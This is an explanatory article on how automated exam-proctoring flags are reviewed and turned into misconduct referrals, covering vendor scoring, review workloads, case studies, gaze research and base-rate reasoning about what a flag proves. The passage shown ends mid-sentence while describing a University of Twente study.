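# How instructors review automated proctoring flags, and how automation bias affects cheating referrals

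## What is a proctoring flag, and what happens between a flag and a misconduct charge?

Automated proctoring software records students while they take an exam on their own computers, usually at home and with no invigilator in the room. It checks the recording for patterns that the vendor or the instructor has defined as suspicious, such as a face missing from the picture or an attempt to open another window, and marks each match with a flag. A person then has to decide what the flagged moment means. The decision can lead to no action, a conversation with the student, or a charge of academic misconduct.

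These products spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, when universities could not gather students in one room. Honorlock, a Florida vendor, administered nine million exams in 2021 at about $5 a test, according to the New York Times' *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm, and a Professor She Had Never Met* (2022). Its competitors include Respondus, Proctorio, ExamSoft and ProctorU. The software typically connects to a course platform such as Canvas or Blackboard, which hosts the exam.

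### What the software records

Answering questions from US senators, Proctorio (2021) divided its features into those that help a school collect and review data about the test-taker and those that block computer functions a student could use to cheat. The school picks the combination for each exam. Depending on the settings, the software may collect webcam video, microphone audio, screen activity, browser activity, identity checks and information about the room, according to Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ*, updated in September 2026.

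Each channel produces its own flags. In the University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts*, "Face-Fail" means the student's face is no longer visible, "Audio Spike" means the sound rose above a set level, and "Focus Lost" means the student tried to leave the test window. Other flags cover right-clicking, copying, visiting an unauthorised website and saying "Hey Siri".

Browser flags are based on events that the computer registers directly, while camera flags depend on a statistical guess about an image. In 2022 Honorlock detected faces with Amazon's Rekognition, which looks for a nose, eyes, eyebrows and a mouth and returns a confidence score that the picture contains a face. Honorlock flagged a student if the tool detected several faces or stopped detecting the only one, and the latter could happen when someone covered their face in frustration. The New York Times reported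 that Honorlock's staff discovered Rekognition was counting faces in photos and posters as extra people in the room.

### From events to a suspicion score

Most vendors also combine the flags into a suspicion score for the whole session, which reviewers use to decide which recordings to look at first. In Respondus Monitor this score is called "Review Priority", and Respondus says it draws on three sources of data. The first is the webcam video, which computer vision software analyses to produce flags such as "Missing from Frame" or "Different person in Frame". The second is the computer and its network connection, which produce events such as video interruptions and attempts to switch applications. The third is the student's interaction with the exam: when it started, when answers were saved, and whether the student left early.

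The software divides these events into flags, which mark possible problems, and milestones, which mark ordinary events such as answering question 7. It then rates the session Low, Medium or High by analysing the flags with "weights and other adjustments" that Respondus does not specify. A green-to-red bar shows the quantity and severity of the flags. The instructor can open a session to see the video, a timeline with flags in red and milestones in blue, and a row of thumbnail images.

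Several of the flags, including those for bad lighting, a disconnected webcam and a slow internet connection, concern the quality of the recording and have little to do with conduct. University of Houston's *How to Review Test Videos with Respondus Monitor* warns instructors that tests lasting less than a minute are often rated High, and that low light or a bright window behind the student can cause the low face detection that leads to some High ratings.

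The rating also depends on instructors' choices, including an adjustable sensitivity level. Respondus explains that Respondus Monitor now flags devices in a student's hand. An instructor who had allowed calculators can untick that category after the exam, and the software then removes the flags and recalculates the class's scores. YouTestMe, a smaller vendor, lets the school give every metric a weight, with a default of 1. A brief noise may be recorded without appearing as a red flag, unless it pulls the session's "credibility score" below a set threshold. Proctorio calculates its equivalent, the "suspicion level", from the severity of the settings the administrator chose, and the level is zero until someone changes it, according to Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*.

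### Activity logs

Course platforms keep activity logs, which are time-stamped lists of events on the platform, even when no proctoring product is running. Instructure's *How do I view a quiz log for a student?* lists four kinds of entry in the Canvas quiz log: the student viewed a question, answered a question, stopped viewing the quiz page, or resumed viewing it. "Stopped viewing" appears when the student closes the tab, opens another one or switches to a different program.

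A log of this kind contains no picture or sound. It records the minute a student left the page and the minute they returned, but not where they went. Some entries do not correspond to anything the student did. For example, when a student answers one question, Canvas's autosave can also mark matching and fill-in-the-blanks questions elsewhere in the quiz as answered.

Instructure, which makes Canvas, tells instructors not to use quiz logs to identify cheating. Its *The Canvas Way vs. Cheating Forensics* accepts that the data can support an inference of cheating in some cases, but calls it a "limited, decontextualized fragment" of what a student does.

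### From the flag to the instructor

In February 2022, for example, a 17-year-old student at Broward College in Florida sat a biology exam in her living room with Honorlock running. A minute into the test, Honorlock raised at least one red flag, its mark for highly suspicious behaviour. She had scrolled through four questions and appeared to look down after reading each one, once for as long as ten seconds.

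The software usually works alone at the detection stage, but some products bring in a person during the exam. Honorlock's live proctors join by chat when a session has a high number of flags. A student can face consequences at this stage, before any instructor has reviewed the flags. One participant in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) used a screen magnifier and leaned towards the screen to see better. She said her test ended midway because she had reached the permitted number of flags. When she explained her movements, the live proctor replied that they were just following procedure.

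The next step is triage, in which somebody, often the instructor, decides which flagged sessions to examine, in what order and how closely. Lamar University's *Reviewing Honorlock Exam Results Quickly* (2025) advises staff to click a "Recommended" filter, which shows only sessions with verified violations or high-priority flags, and then go straight to the flagged moment. Instructors who use the filter won't see the other sessions unless they look for them. The University of Michigan's *Respondus Monitor Review Procedure* requires faculty or designated staff to check every session with a High rating, and recommends reviewing new results within 48 hours.

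Elsewhere, someone other than the instructor reviews the flag first. With Meazure Learning's *Review+*, a service on the ProctorU platform, the university receives an incident report only if a company proctor has confirmed that the activity breaks the exam's rules. Boise State uses its own proctors. According to the university's *Virtual Proctoring FAQ*, they view every session, take accommodations and circumstances into account, and usually close accidental incidents without telling the instructor, though the student may get a courtesy email with advice for next time.

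The reviewer sees the video alongside the software's label for each flagged moment. ExamSoft's *Tips for A.I.-Assisted Exam Integrity Reviews* recommends watching the first few minutes for a baseline impression of the student and the room. It also offers innocent explanations for the labels. A student looking off-screen may be thinking or may be reading a cheat sheet on the wall, and a "test taker missing" label may appear because the student is wearing a scarf. The reviewer can mark the session as resolved, escalate it to a colleague, or record a confirmed breach. Reviewers cannot edit or delete their notes after submitting them, and the notes may come up later at an integrity hearing.

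In the Broward case, the professor reviewed the video. She wrote to the student, "You were flagged by Honorlock," and added that the recording showed the student frequently looking down and away before answering questions. The New York Times examined a 50-second clip from the hour-long recording and found it ambiguous. The student might have been looking at the table, a phone or notes, and she answered no questions during the clip.

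That email was also the first contact with the student, and it already contained a zero for the exam and notice that the professor was referring the case to the dean of student affairs, whose office handles misconduct. The newspaper described her as a rare example of an accused student who received the evidence, in her case the clip. Christopher Newport University, for instance, makes Respondus reports and videos available to instructors but not to students. Florida State University's *Instructor Honorlock Video Proctoring Guide* (2021) notes that accused students have a right to all the relevant materials, but that handing over a screen recording would expose the exam questions. It recommends a video meeting instead.

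### Referral, hearing and sanction

Wisconsin's public universities follow a different order from Broward's. Chapter UWS 14 of the state's administrative code requires an instructor who suspects misconduct to offer the student a prompt discussion before imposing any penalty. The instructor explains why they suspect misconduct, and the student can respond. If the instructor then concludes that no misconduct took place or that no sanction is warranted, the case ends without a written report.

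If the instructor still believes that the student cheated, the next step depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | Who acts | Route to a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Oral reprimand, private written reprimand, or repeating the work | Instructor | Student may request one within 10 days |
| Lower or failing grade, removal from the course, or reprimand on file | Instructor, in a written report to the student with a copy to the student affairs officer | Student may request one within 10 days; otherwise the finding is final |
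| Probation, suspension or expulsion | Investigating officer, after a report from the instructor | Automatic, unless the student waives it in writing |

The investigating officer must offer the student another discussion and consult the instructor, and can also drop the case. At a hearing, a committee receives the instructor's written account of the facts. The student can question witnesses against them, present evidence and bring a representative. The instructor may testify but does not run the proceedings, and the committee can choose a different sanction from the one proposed. UW-Stevens Point asks both sides before the hearing for the evidence behind the decision, which in a proctoring case would include the recording. The recording may have been deleted by then. Boise State, for example, deletes its session recordings after six months, and Canvas quiz logs last no longer than that.

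The committee must also apply a standard of proof, which sets how convincing the case has to be. Under the lower of the two usual standards, called a preponderance of the evidence, the evidence must persuade a reasonable person that the accusation is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence must show that the accusation is highly probable, but it need not remove every reasonable doubt. Wisconsin requires the higher standard for suspension or expulsion and the lower one for everything else.

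At Broward, the student told the dean and her professor by video that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory. They found her "responsible" for "noncompliance with directions", not specifically for using notes or a phone. The zero stood, and she received a warning on her record.

### Bias, base rates and thresholds

The software correctly detected that she looked down, but people inferred that she was cheating. Two biases can distort that judgment. Automation bias means giving an automated signal more weight than it deserves, either by accepting a wrong alert or by missing what the software did not flag. Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence to support an existing suspicion, as when an instructor who expects cheating takes every downward glance for a look at hidden notes. Automation bias can reinforce confirmation bias. Joy Buolamwini, a computer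 researcher who has studied bias in face-analysis software, told the New York Times that the stigma on students of colour can worsen "when a machine label feeds into confirmation bias". The newspaper did not establish that either bias decided the Broward case.

A reviewer's decision threshold is how strong the evidence must look before they uphold a flag or refer a student. Two instructors may agree that a student looked down twelve times but disagree about whether to refer the student, because one of them wants to see a phone first. A phone on the video would be independent corroboration, meaning evidence that comes from neither the flag nor the ambiguous behaviour that triggered it.

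The base rate is the share of all exam sessions, flagged or not, that involve cheating. When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest students than dishonest ones.

### Who is responsible for the decision

Vendors divide the responsibility in much the same way, with the software flagging behaviour and the educator deciding what it means. Proctorio's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the product as "incapable of making a decision" and says that the administrator selects which behaviours to flag. Respondus tells instructors, "Flags aren't cheating". Honorlock's *Templated Proctoring Policy*, which schools can adapt, leaves the instructor to determine whether dishonesty occurred.

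In 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, criticised this position by comparing the vendors' advertising with what they told the US Senate. ProctorU had offered "fully automated online proctoring", and Proctorio had promoted its automated "suspicion ratings". Proctorio told senators that its software made no inaccurate determinations about exam integrity because it made no determinations. EFF argued that companies cannot advertise their detection as effective and then blame schools for the mistakes.

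The vendors' defence holds for individual flags, since "looked away" can be accurate without implying anything about cheating. It is weaker for the suspicion score. A name like "suspicion level" is hardly neutral, and Respondus's weights help determine which sessions are rated High. If an instructor opens only those sessions, the software has determined which students face scrutiny, no matter who signs the finding.

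Some of the wording has softened. UCA's *Respondus Monitor*, a university help page with what appears to be an older version of the vendor's guide, describes software that "flags suspicious behavior" and a coloured bar that conveys "the risk level". Respondus's current guide refers to events that might require closer review. Detection has also expanded, with Respondus (2026) adding an optional second camera as a beta feature in February.

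Other vendors have people review flags before instructors see them. ProctorU stopped selling its AI-only service in 2021. Honorlock's *The AI-Only Trap*, a marketing page, concedes that AI proctoring flags coughing and shifting in a chair, and offers live proctors who filter out false positives before they reach faculty. Some sessions then arrive labeled "Confirmed", which Lamar University tells its staff means a human-verified violation. That label is hard to reconcile with a Honorlock spokeswoman's 2022 statement that the company does not interpret students' actions because doing so is hard. EFF had warned that more human review by vendors might lead teachers to overlook even more false flags, because they would trust the company's decision.

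Newer features automate more of the review. YuJa's *Verity v26.1.0 Release* introduced AI-written summaries of a test-taker's results and a way for instructors to add flags the software missed. Talview's *For simpler, more secure exam proctoring* describes flagging as what "traditional" products do and advertises an AI agent, Alvy, that can intervene on its own during the exam, before any instructor review.

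## How much flagged material is there, and how much of it does anyone review?

Vendors leave the decision to the instructor, but instructors can only judge the flags they open, and large universities produce many recordings. Proctorio monitored 329,013 assessments at the University of Colorado Boulder in the 2020–21 academic year, according to the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Proctorio Review at CU-Boulder Report* (2021). Proctorio had monitored about 29,000 in total from 2017 to 2019. Between 109 and 358 instructors used the software each term. If every 2020–21 assessment produced a recording and each recording took three and a half minutes to review, the full set would take more than 19,000 hours, or about 25 hours per instructor per term.

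According to Brigham Young University's *Proctorio FAQ*, instructors there must personally review every flagged event, and stricter settings give them more events to review. Few institutions have checked whether instructors do these reviews.

### The University of Iowa audit

The University of Iowa is an exception. Auditors for the Iowa Board of Regents, which oversees the state's public universities, examined its online courses from autumn 2019, before the pandemic. Instructors were using Proctorio, and the university's Distance and Online Education department had offered to review the alerts for them. Vanessa Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, reported that 73 percent of instructors declined. Only 14 percent of the alerts in their courses were reviewed, compared with more than 90 percent in the courses of the 27 percent who accepted.

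The auditors worried about missed cheating, not false accusations. They wanted a process that would hold instructors accountable for alerts they did not review properly. The university instead made departmental review the default, which took most of the work away from instructors. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020), a summary of that autumn's audits, omits the percentages but includes the recommendation to review Proctorio alerts consistently. The board had closed its follow-up by September 2022, according to the Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2022), which does not give a new review rate.

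Inside Higher Ed later misreported the 14 percent as the share of faculty members who were analysing their Proctorio results, and EFF repeated the error. The auditors had measured the share of alerts analysed, and only in courses whose instructors had declined help. The rate for all courses must have been higher. If every instructor had received the same number of alerts, it would have been about 35 percent (0.73 × 14 + 0.27 × 90).

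Instructors chose whether to have central staff review their alerts, so the comparison between central and instructor review was not an experiment. Those who declined may have cared less about the alerts, or may have wanted proctoring mainly as a deterrent. Still, central staff would probably have opened most of those alerts too, because reviewing them was their job. A more serious limitation is that the percentages measure how many alerts people reviewed, not how well they judged them. Central staff may also know less than the instructor about what a particular exam allowed.

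The 2020 default no longer applies to all of Iowa's online exams. The university now uses Honorlock, and its *Guidelines for using Honorlock through spring 2026* told students that their course instructor would review any report of suspicious activity. The pharmacy college, which uses ExamSoft's monitoring product, has a more centralised system. According to the University of Iowa College of Pharmacy, trained proctors review the flags and videos and pass probable problems to an assessment manager for a second review. Only concerns that the manager finds credible go to the associate deans, for consideration by the college's Honor Council. Students can file an incident report if, for example, a child interrupts them or their phone rings, and the reviewers take it into account.

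### ProctorU's figures and the end of its AI-only product

In May 2021, ProctorU announced that it would stop selling services in which software recorded and flagged exams and customers did all the reviewing. ProctorU (2021) said that schools and testing bodies were reviewing only about 11 percent of the sessions its software had flagged as suspicious. *Are colleges checking AI's work in remote exam proctoring?* (2021) reports that the company had sold this package, its cheapest, on the condition that instructors would review the reports. Jarrod Morgan, ProctorU's founder, said instructors were not doing so.

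It is unclear what the 11 percent is a share of. ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, wrote in Times Higher Education that customers were reviewing 11 percent of "the sessions we have recorded", which would include sessions with no flags. Inside Higher Ed gave another version, in which about 10 percent of faculty members review the video. These could describe very different behaviour. If a class produces 100 recordings, 20 of them with flags, and the instructor opens 11 of the flagged ones, the instructor has reviewed 11 percent of all the recordings but 55 percent of the flagged sessions. The press release has the most specific wording, but it does not give the number of sessions or the period they cover.

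ProctorU also estimated that reviewing a 60-minute exam for a class of 150 students can take nine hours, and McFarland put the figure at "more than nine hours". Nine hours is about 3.6 minutes per student, so the estimate assumes that the reviewer skips most of the footage. Watching every recording in full at normal speed would take 150 hours.

Honorlock gives its customers a much lower estimate. In November 2025, Lamar University, drawing on the vendor's guidance, told its staff to expect review to take 30 minutes or less per 100 sessions. That is at most 18 seconds per session, or 45 minutes for ProctorU's class of 150. The estimate is lower partly because it averages in sessions that instructors never open, and partly because Honorlock's live proctors deal with some problems during the exam. Each estimate suits the company behind it, since ProctorU was arguing that instructors could not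 cope with the work and Honorlock sells a product that is supposed to make it manageable. Neither estimate comes with an explanation of how it was measured.

ProctorU also had a commercial interest in the change. Young (2021) noted in *Amid Objections to Automated Proctoring, One Company Abandons the Practice* that the company's longer-standing business was live proctoring by people. Jodi Feeney, the chief operating officer of Respondus, said that a typical university paid less than 25 cents per session for her company's automated product, while live proctoring often cost $25 per exam. She doubted that ProctorU had ever been willing to undercut its "lucrative human proctoring service". Proctorio told Young that live proctoring has its own problems, including inconsistent quality and weaker data security. Both companies were defending the cheaper product they sell. Shea Swauger, a librarian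 and researcher at the University of Colorado Denver who is critical of proctoring tools, had no such product to defend and called ProctorU's announcement "ethics-washing".

This is a good reason to be careful with ProctorU's numbers, but not to dismiss them. The Iowa auditors, who had no product to sell, found a similarly low rate among instructors who reviewed their own alerts.

Under ProctorU's new policy, an employee of the company would review every session that the software flagged, according to eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring*. McFarland claimed that faculty have 85 percent fewer incidents to review when a proctor is involved, but he did not explain how the company knew that its proctors had dismissed the right incidents.

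Students using Record+, which used to be ProctorU's entry-level automated product, still take exams without a live proctor. Meazure Learning, ProctorU's parent company, says its staff now review the recordings within 72 hours, and 99 percent of them within a day. The University of Illinois' *Enabling ProctorU Record+ on Exams in Moodle LTI Courses*, updated for spring 2026, still describes Record+ as "an automated proctoring service", so instructors may not realise that someone has already reviewed the recording.

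### From 6,670 flags to ten findings at Otago

The University of Otago in New Zealand used ExamSoft for its health sciences exams and some accounting exams in the first semester of 2020. Gourley (2020), in *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem*, published figures that the student magazine Critic had obtained through an official information request. They make it possible to follow the flags from the software to a finding:

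| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams taken | 8,188 | – | 100% |
| Exams flagged | 6,670 | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Videos watched | 351 | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Cases investigated | 13 | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| Misconduct confirmed | 10 | 76.9% | 0.12% |

About one in 667 flagged exams led to a confirmed case. The university had asked ExamSoft to "set broad parameters", which produced more reports than usual. Each report included comments explaining the flag, and the first round of review relied on these comments. Invigilators then watched 351 videos. For the other 6,319 flagged exams, review ended with the comments. The process delayed the grades of 87 students.

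At ProctorU's rate of 3.6 minutes per session, reviewing 351 videos would take about 21 hours, and reviewing all 6,670 would take about 400. Full investigations take longer. According to a leaked staff email reported by Critic, reviewing all the evidence took an estimated two to three hours per case. That estimate covered suspected misconduct in all of Otago's online exams. The integrity office had to recruit help from across the university. Grant Miller, in *Misconduct cases largely low-level*, reported 131 cases that semester, which would take 262 to 393 hours at that rate. Only 15 of them came from ExamSoft exams, two more than in Critic's figures. Of the 131, staff cleared 27 students, classed 61 cases as unintentional or naive and 37 as intentional or repeat offences, and had yet to resolve six.

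Otago's figures measure how much work the flags created. They don't show that 99.85 percent of the flags were wrong, because nobody knows how many of the students had cheated. If one in a hundred of the 6,319 exams that staff set aside after reading the comments had involved cheating, the university would have missed 63 cases, six times as many as it confirmed. Students may also have cheated in the 1,518 exams that ExamSoft did not flag. Some students whose videos the invigilators watched may have cheated without leaving enough evidence to justify an investigation, and a confirmed finding can be mistaken.

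The same caution applies to the October 2020 California bar exam. According to EFF, ExamSoft flagged over a third of the examinees, and reviewers later cleared 98 percent of those flagged. Neither set of figures includes the base rate of cheating, which is needed to calculate the probability that a flagged student cheated.

### Unopened flags and hasty accusations

Flags can fail in two opposite ways. The first is that nobody opens them, so any cheating they marked goes unnoticed. In standards that ProctorU quoted in its announcement, two testing associations accept that recording an exam may be more secure than leaving it unproctored, but only "provided the videos are all actually reviewed" by people who know what to look for.

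Unwatched recordings could still deter cheating. Faculty who used Proctorio at Boulder believed that the possibility of being caught kept wavering students honest, but that determined cheats would find a way. The Boulder Faculty Assembly acknowledged that it had consulted a disproportionate number of enthusiastic users. McFarland argued that students soon realize their teacher doesn't have time to watch all the videos before returning scores the next morning. Neither side offered data on how students behave once they suspect nobody is watching.

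In the second failure, someone acts on a flag after only glancing at the report, or without watching the video at all. Swauger said that some institutions do not understand that the software is fallible and may act on its reports without reviewing them. Morgan gave the example of a student who talks to her four-year-old during a test. The software would flag her for talking, but anyone who watched the clip would see that she was not cheating. The University of Iowa's *Sample Message*, a template letter for instructors, covers a similar case. The instructor writes that a high suspicion level appears to come from sound in the room and that they do not believe the student committed misconduct, which they could honestly say only after reviewing the recording.

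Activity logs can lead to the same problem without video. In 2021, Dartmouth's medical school accused 17 students of cheating based on Canvas data, eCampus News reported. Critics protested that technology alone could not reliably identify cheating.

It is harder to say how often instructors accuse students hastily. That would require knowing the share of penalised students whose instructor never watched the recording, which neither ProctorU nor the Iowa auditors reported. EFF took the claim that only 10 percent of faculty review the videos as evidence that instructors were punishing students over unreviewed flags, "perhaps the majority of the time". The figure does not support this, because an instructor has to do something to start a misconduct case, so a flag that nobody opens will usually have no consequences. EFF had a better case for asking vendors to publish how many videos people review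 and how many flags they dismiss.

Lack of time contributes to both failures, and fixing one can make the other worse. If a university holds instructors accountable for every unreviewed alert, as the Iowa auditors recommended, a busy instructor can comply by glancing at each one. The University of Michigan procedure, for example, has staff tick a "Reviewed" box for each completed review, but the tick does not show how long they spent on the video.

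The University of Michigan's Dearborn campus avoided the problem by prohibiting remote proctoring in 2021. Its associate provost, Mitchel Sollenberger, told Young that he preferred more frequent, lower-stakes tests, though he accepted that these could mean more work for professors.

### Tools that rank cases for review

Most institutions that still use proctoring rely on software to sort the sessions. According to Lamar University, Honorlock's flags have four levels: low risk, medium risk, high risk and "Confirmed". Background noise or a baseball cap is low risk, frequently looking off-screen or leaving the camera's view is medium risk, and a phone, a second person or a blocked camera is high risk. The "Recommended" filter hides sessions with only low- or medium-risk flags, so an instructor who uses it could miss a student who reads from notes beside the monitor and is flagged only for looking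 away.

Measured review times are rare. One set comes from a programming course at Purdue University, where staff used a tool called Argus to look for homework written with the help of a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (Racovan, May and colleagues, *Argus*, 2026). Students write their code on a university server, which saves a version each time they test it. Argus searches these versions for features of the C programming language that the course has not taught, and for style that departs from the course's conventions. It gives each indicator a weight that reflects how often staff have seen it in LLM-written code, and reduces the weight if many students in the class use the same feature, since the assignment may call for it.

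Argus also adds points when a student finishes unusually quickly, or when at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more per minute, which suggests pasting. Staff can see each indicator within the student's code and follow the total, called an H-score, over time. A high score that drops sharply just before the deadline often means the student has removed code they thought would look suspicious.

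In spring 2026 the course produced 381,748 saved versions across 7,769 submissions, too many for staff to read, so they reviewed the 300 students with the highest H-scores, plus anyone in the top 150 for a single assignment. Three people judged the students independently and then met to reach a consensus. Each spent about eight hours, with a median of roughly a minute and a half per student. Obvious cases often took less than a minute, and borderline ones took five minutes or more. In an informal comparison, reviewing one student's work without Argus took more than ten minutes. At ten minutes per student, the three reviewers would have needed a combined 150 hours for 300 students, instead of about 24.

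Exam video takes longer to skim than code and often contains less evidence, so these times can't be used to estimate how long video review takes. A webcam clip may show only that a student looked down, which is weaker evidence than a saved code history that shows a program appearing all at once.

The reviewers concluded that 267 of the 584 students who completed the first midterm, or 45.7 percent, had used LLM assistance. They lacked enough evidence to pursue only four of the 150 students with the highest scores. Some of these four had copied code from the assignment description, while others had used untaught features in a consistent way that suggested earlier programming experience.

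Such close agreement could mean the ranking is accurate or the reviewers trusted it too much. They worked from the top of the list down, so they knew which students the software had ranked as most suspicious. Other evidence is more independent. Average Argus scores were close to zero in 2020 and 2022, before LLM coding assistants were widely available, which suggests that the software gave few high scores to students who wrote their own code. In 2026, the students whom reviewers flagged averaged 61.9 percent on supervised, in-person exams, compared with 73.5 percent for the rest. The gap supports the ranking for the group as a whole, but a low exam mark is weak evidence against any one student.

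Part of the time saved comes from not reviewing everyone. At a minute and a half per student, eight hours is enough for about 320 students, so the reviewers probably never looked at a large part of the class. The 317 students without a flag would then include some the reviewers had cleared and others whose work they had not opened.

Racovan and colleagues accept that some cases will be missed because, they argue, a missed case affects only that student's own learning, while a false accusation can do lasting damage to a student's record and wellbeing. This is reasonable for weekly homework but less convincing for a final or licensing exam, where a successful cheater may gain a place or a qualification at another candidate's expense.

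To estimate how many cheaters a ranking has placed near the bottom, reviewers would have to open a random sample of low-ranked sessions and judge them without seeing the score. Lamar University encourages its staff to look around the results even when Honorlock has flagged nothing, but only so that they get used to the interface.

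## How much does a flag prove?

A reviewer who opens a flagged session has to decide whether the flagged event happened, whether it broke one of the exam's rules, and whether it shows that the student cheated, meaning that they used or sought help the exam did not allow. Watching the clip usually settles only the first question, though a few seconds of video can seem to settle all three.

### An event, a broken rule and cheating

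Suppose a video shows a student holding a phone during an exam. The reviewer has to check the exam's instructions to know whether that broke a rule, because the instructor may have allowed phones as calculators. The reviewer also needs some evidence of what the phone was for to know whether the student cheated. A student who silences an incoming call has broken a no-phones rule but has had no help with the answers.

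Vendors' labels are only partial evidence of cheating. The University of Florida's list of Honorlock alerts rates a second device "in view" as medium risk and one "in use" as high risk, but neither label shows what was on the device's screen. The University of Missouri System's *Defining Honorlock in-exam flags for students* describes flags as "not always indicative of a violation".

The penalties can differ too. Honorlock's template policy suggests a warning email or a small grade penalty, such as 10 percent off the exam, for students who do not follow testing procedures. The policy covers suspected dishonesty under a separate heading.

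Proctoring software flagged 3,190 examinees in the October 2020 California bar exam. Staff watched the footage and narrowed the list to about 400, and the State Bar eventually affirmed 47 cases, or 1.5 percent of those flagged, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). Some of the 47 had left the camera's view or had an electronic device in the exam area, offences that the bar called "indisputable" and for which it allowed no hearing. Some had food or drink with them. An examinee can do any of these things without getting help with an answer, so the 1.5 percent measures broken rules, and the share whom the bar proved to have cheated may be lower.

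Some of the accusations weren't clearly about anything the examinee did. Lawyers for the examinees told the ABA Journal (*While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*) that the bar's 432 violation notices cited problems such as audio not working and eyes intermittently out of the webcam's view. One of the lawyers, Erin Joyce, said the bar had issued notices without anyone reviewing the flagged files, which contradicts the bar's account. Staff later looked for "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation before affirming a notice, and most of the notices were not affirmed.

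### What a downward glance can mean

Gaze flags are the weakest evidence of cheating, because honest students look away from the screen too. *Averting the gaze disengages the environment and facilitates remembering* (Glenberg et al., 1998) reports five experiments, which found that people often look away when asked a moderately difficult question, and do so more as the thinking gets harder. Embarrassment alone could not explain this. Later research, summarised in *Neurophysiological indicators of internal attention*, found that looking away helps with mental arithmetic, especially when there is a lot to see. Exams contain many moderately difficult questions, so a reviewer should expect honest students to look away often, and most often on the questions they find hardest.

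Observers don't necessarily take a downward look as a sign that someone is trying to remember something. In *Gaze direction as a facial cue of memory retrieval state*, Servais, Hurter and Barbeau (2022) showed 160 adults simple drawings of faces and asked them to pick the mental state that best matched each one. When the eyes pointed straight down, 32 percent of the answers were shyness, 15 percent were looking for something and 12 percent were lying. Only 2 percent were thinking of general knowledge, the kind of memory that many exams test. That answer rose to between 17 and 25 percent when the eyes pointed upwards, depending on the exact direction.

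In a second experiment with more realistic faces, participants attributed a slight downward look to thinking of personal memories in 35 percent of answers, but still attributed it to thinking of general knowledge in only 4 percent. The participants were not judging exam videos, and their impressions don't show what people who look down are doing. But the results suggest that a reviewer may fail to consider the innocent explanation, particularly if the student looks down instead of up.

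The recording often cannot settle the matter either. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, staff who reviewed Proctorio recordings pointed out that a laptop camera shows nothing below the chest. A careful student could use a phone or notes there unseen, and an honest student who looks at an empty desk cannot prove it was empty.

Better gaze tracking would help only a little. The tool in *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) plots the direction of the student's gaze in every frame, so a proctor who notices one suspicious glance can find all the others in the same direction. The plot shows the angle of the gaze, not the exact place on the screen where it lands. Repeated glances in one direction could mean notes taped to the wall, but also a window, a clock or a habit.

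### The probability that a flagged student cheated

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of cases of one kind with the number of the other:

odds of cheating after the evidence = odds of cheating before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the student cheated, divided by the probability of seeing it if the student was honest. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally common among cheaters and honest students, so it should not change anyone's mind about whether the student cheated.

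Suppose, using invented numbers, that students cheat in 5 percent of 1,000 exam sessions. The software flags 60 percent of the sessions with cheating and 10 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 flagged students, 30 cheated, so the probability that a flagged student cheated is 24 percent. The odds form gives the same answer. Before the flag, the odds that a student cheated are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6, so the odds after the flag are 6 to 19. That is a probability of 6 out of 25, or 24 percent.

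The probability that the software flags an honest student is different from the probability that a flagged student is honest. If the software flags 10 percent of honest students, a flagged student is not necessarily 90 percent likely to have cheated. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which analyses a test for students who copy answers from AI assistants, also warns that a test's error rates do not directly equal the probability that a flagged student copied.

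The probability that a flagged student cheated depends heavily on the base rate of cheating. If only 1 percent of the sessions involve cheating and the software performs as before, it flags 6 cheaters and 99 honest students, and the probability falls from 24 percent to just under 6 percent. *Fighting Fire with Fire* therefore reports its results for base rates of both 1 and 5 percent.

Nobody knows the true rate of cheating on a typical online exam. ProctorU told the New York Times that it had found some kind of academic misconduct in over 200,000 of three million tests, or about 7 percent. The figure omits cheating that the company's proctors missed, and it may include rule violations that weren't cheating.

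Surveys give much higher numbers, but they measure the share of students who cheat rather than the share of exam sessions with cheating. Newton and Essex (2023), in *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams*, combined 19 studies with 4,672 participants and found that 44.7 percent admitted to cheating in an online exam. Someone who cheated in one exam out of twenty counts the same as someone who cheated in all of them, so using 44.7 percent as the base rate in the calculation would be a mistake. However, Newton and Essex think that many students in these surveys who cheated probably did not admit it.

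Evidence about a whole class can raise the estimated base rate of cheating without identifying who cheated. At Brown University in spring 2026, an economics class averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final, counting only the 59 students who took both. The professor concluded that at least 50 of the 86 students who took the midterm had used AI on it. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found almost no correlation (0.06) between students' two scores. They would have expected roughly 0.4 to 0.7 if both exams had measured the same ability.

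AI use on the midterm could explain this, but so could a final that tested largely different material. Topaz and Bahl concluded that the scores cannot identify which students, if any, used AI, and do not by themselves justify sanctions against anyone. A reviewer could reasonably start with a higher base rate of cheating for such a class. But that rate would apply equally to its honest students, so the reviewer would need other evidence to distinguish them from those who cheated.

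The likelihood ratio is also hard to measure, because researchers have to know who cheated. It can't be calculated from Otago's ten confirmed cases among 6,670 flagged exams, since nobody knows how many students there cheated unnoticed. Bergmans and colleagues avoided this problem by paying 30 computer science students at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, to take a mock exam under Proctorio. The researchers told six students to cheat and five of the honest students to act nervous.

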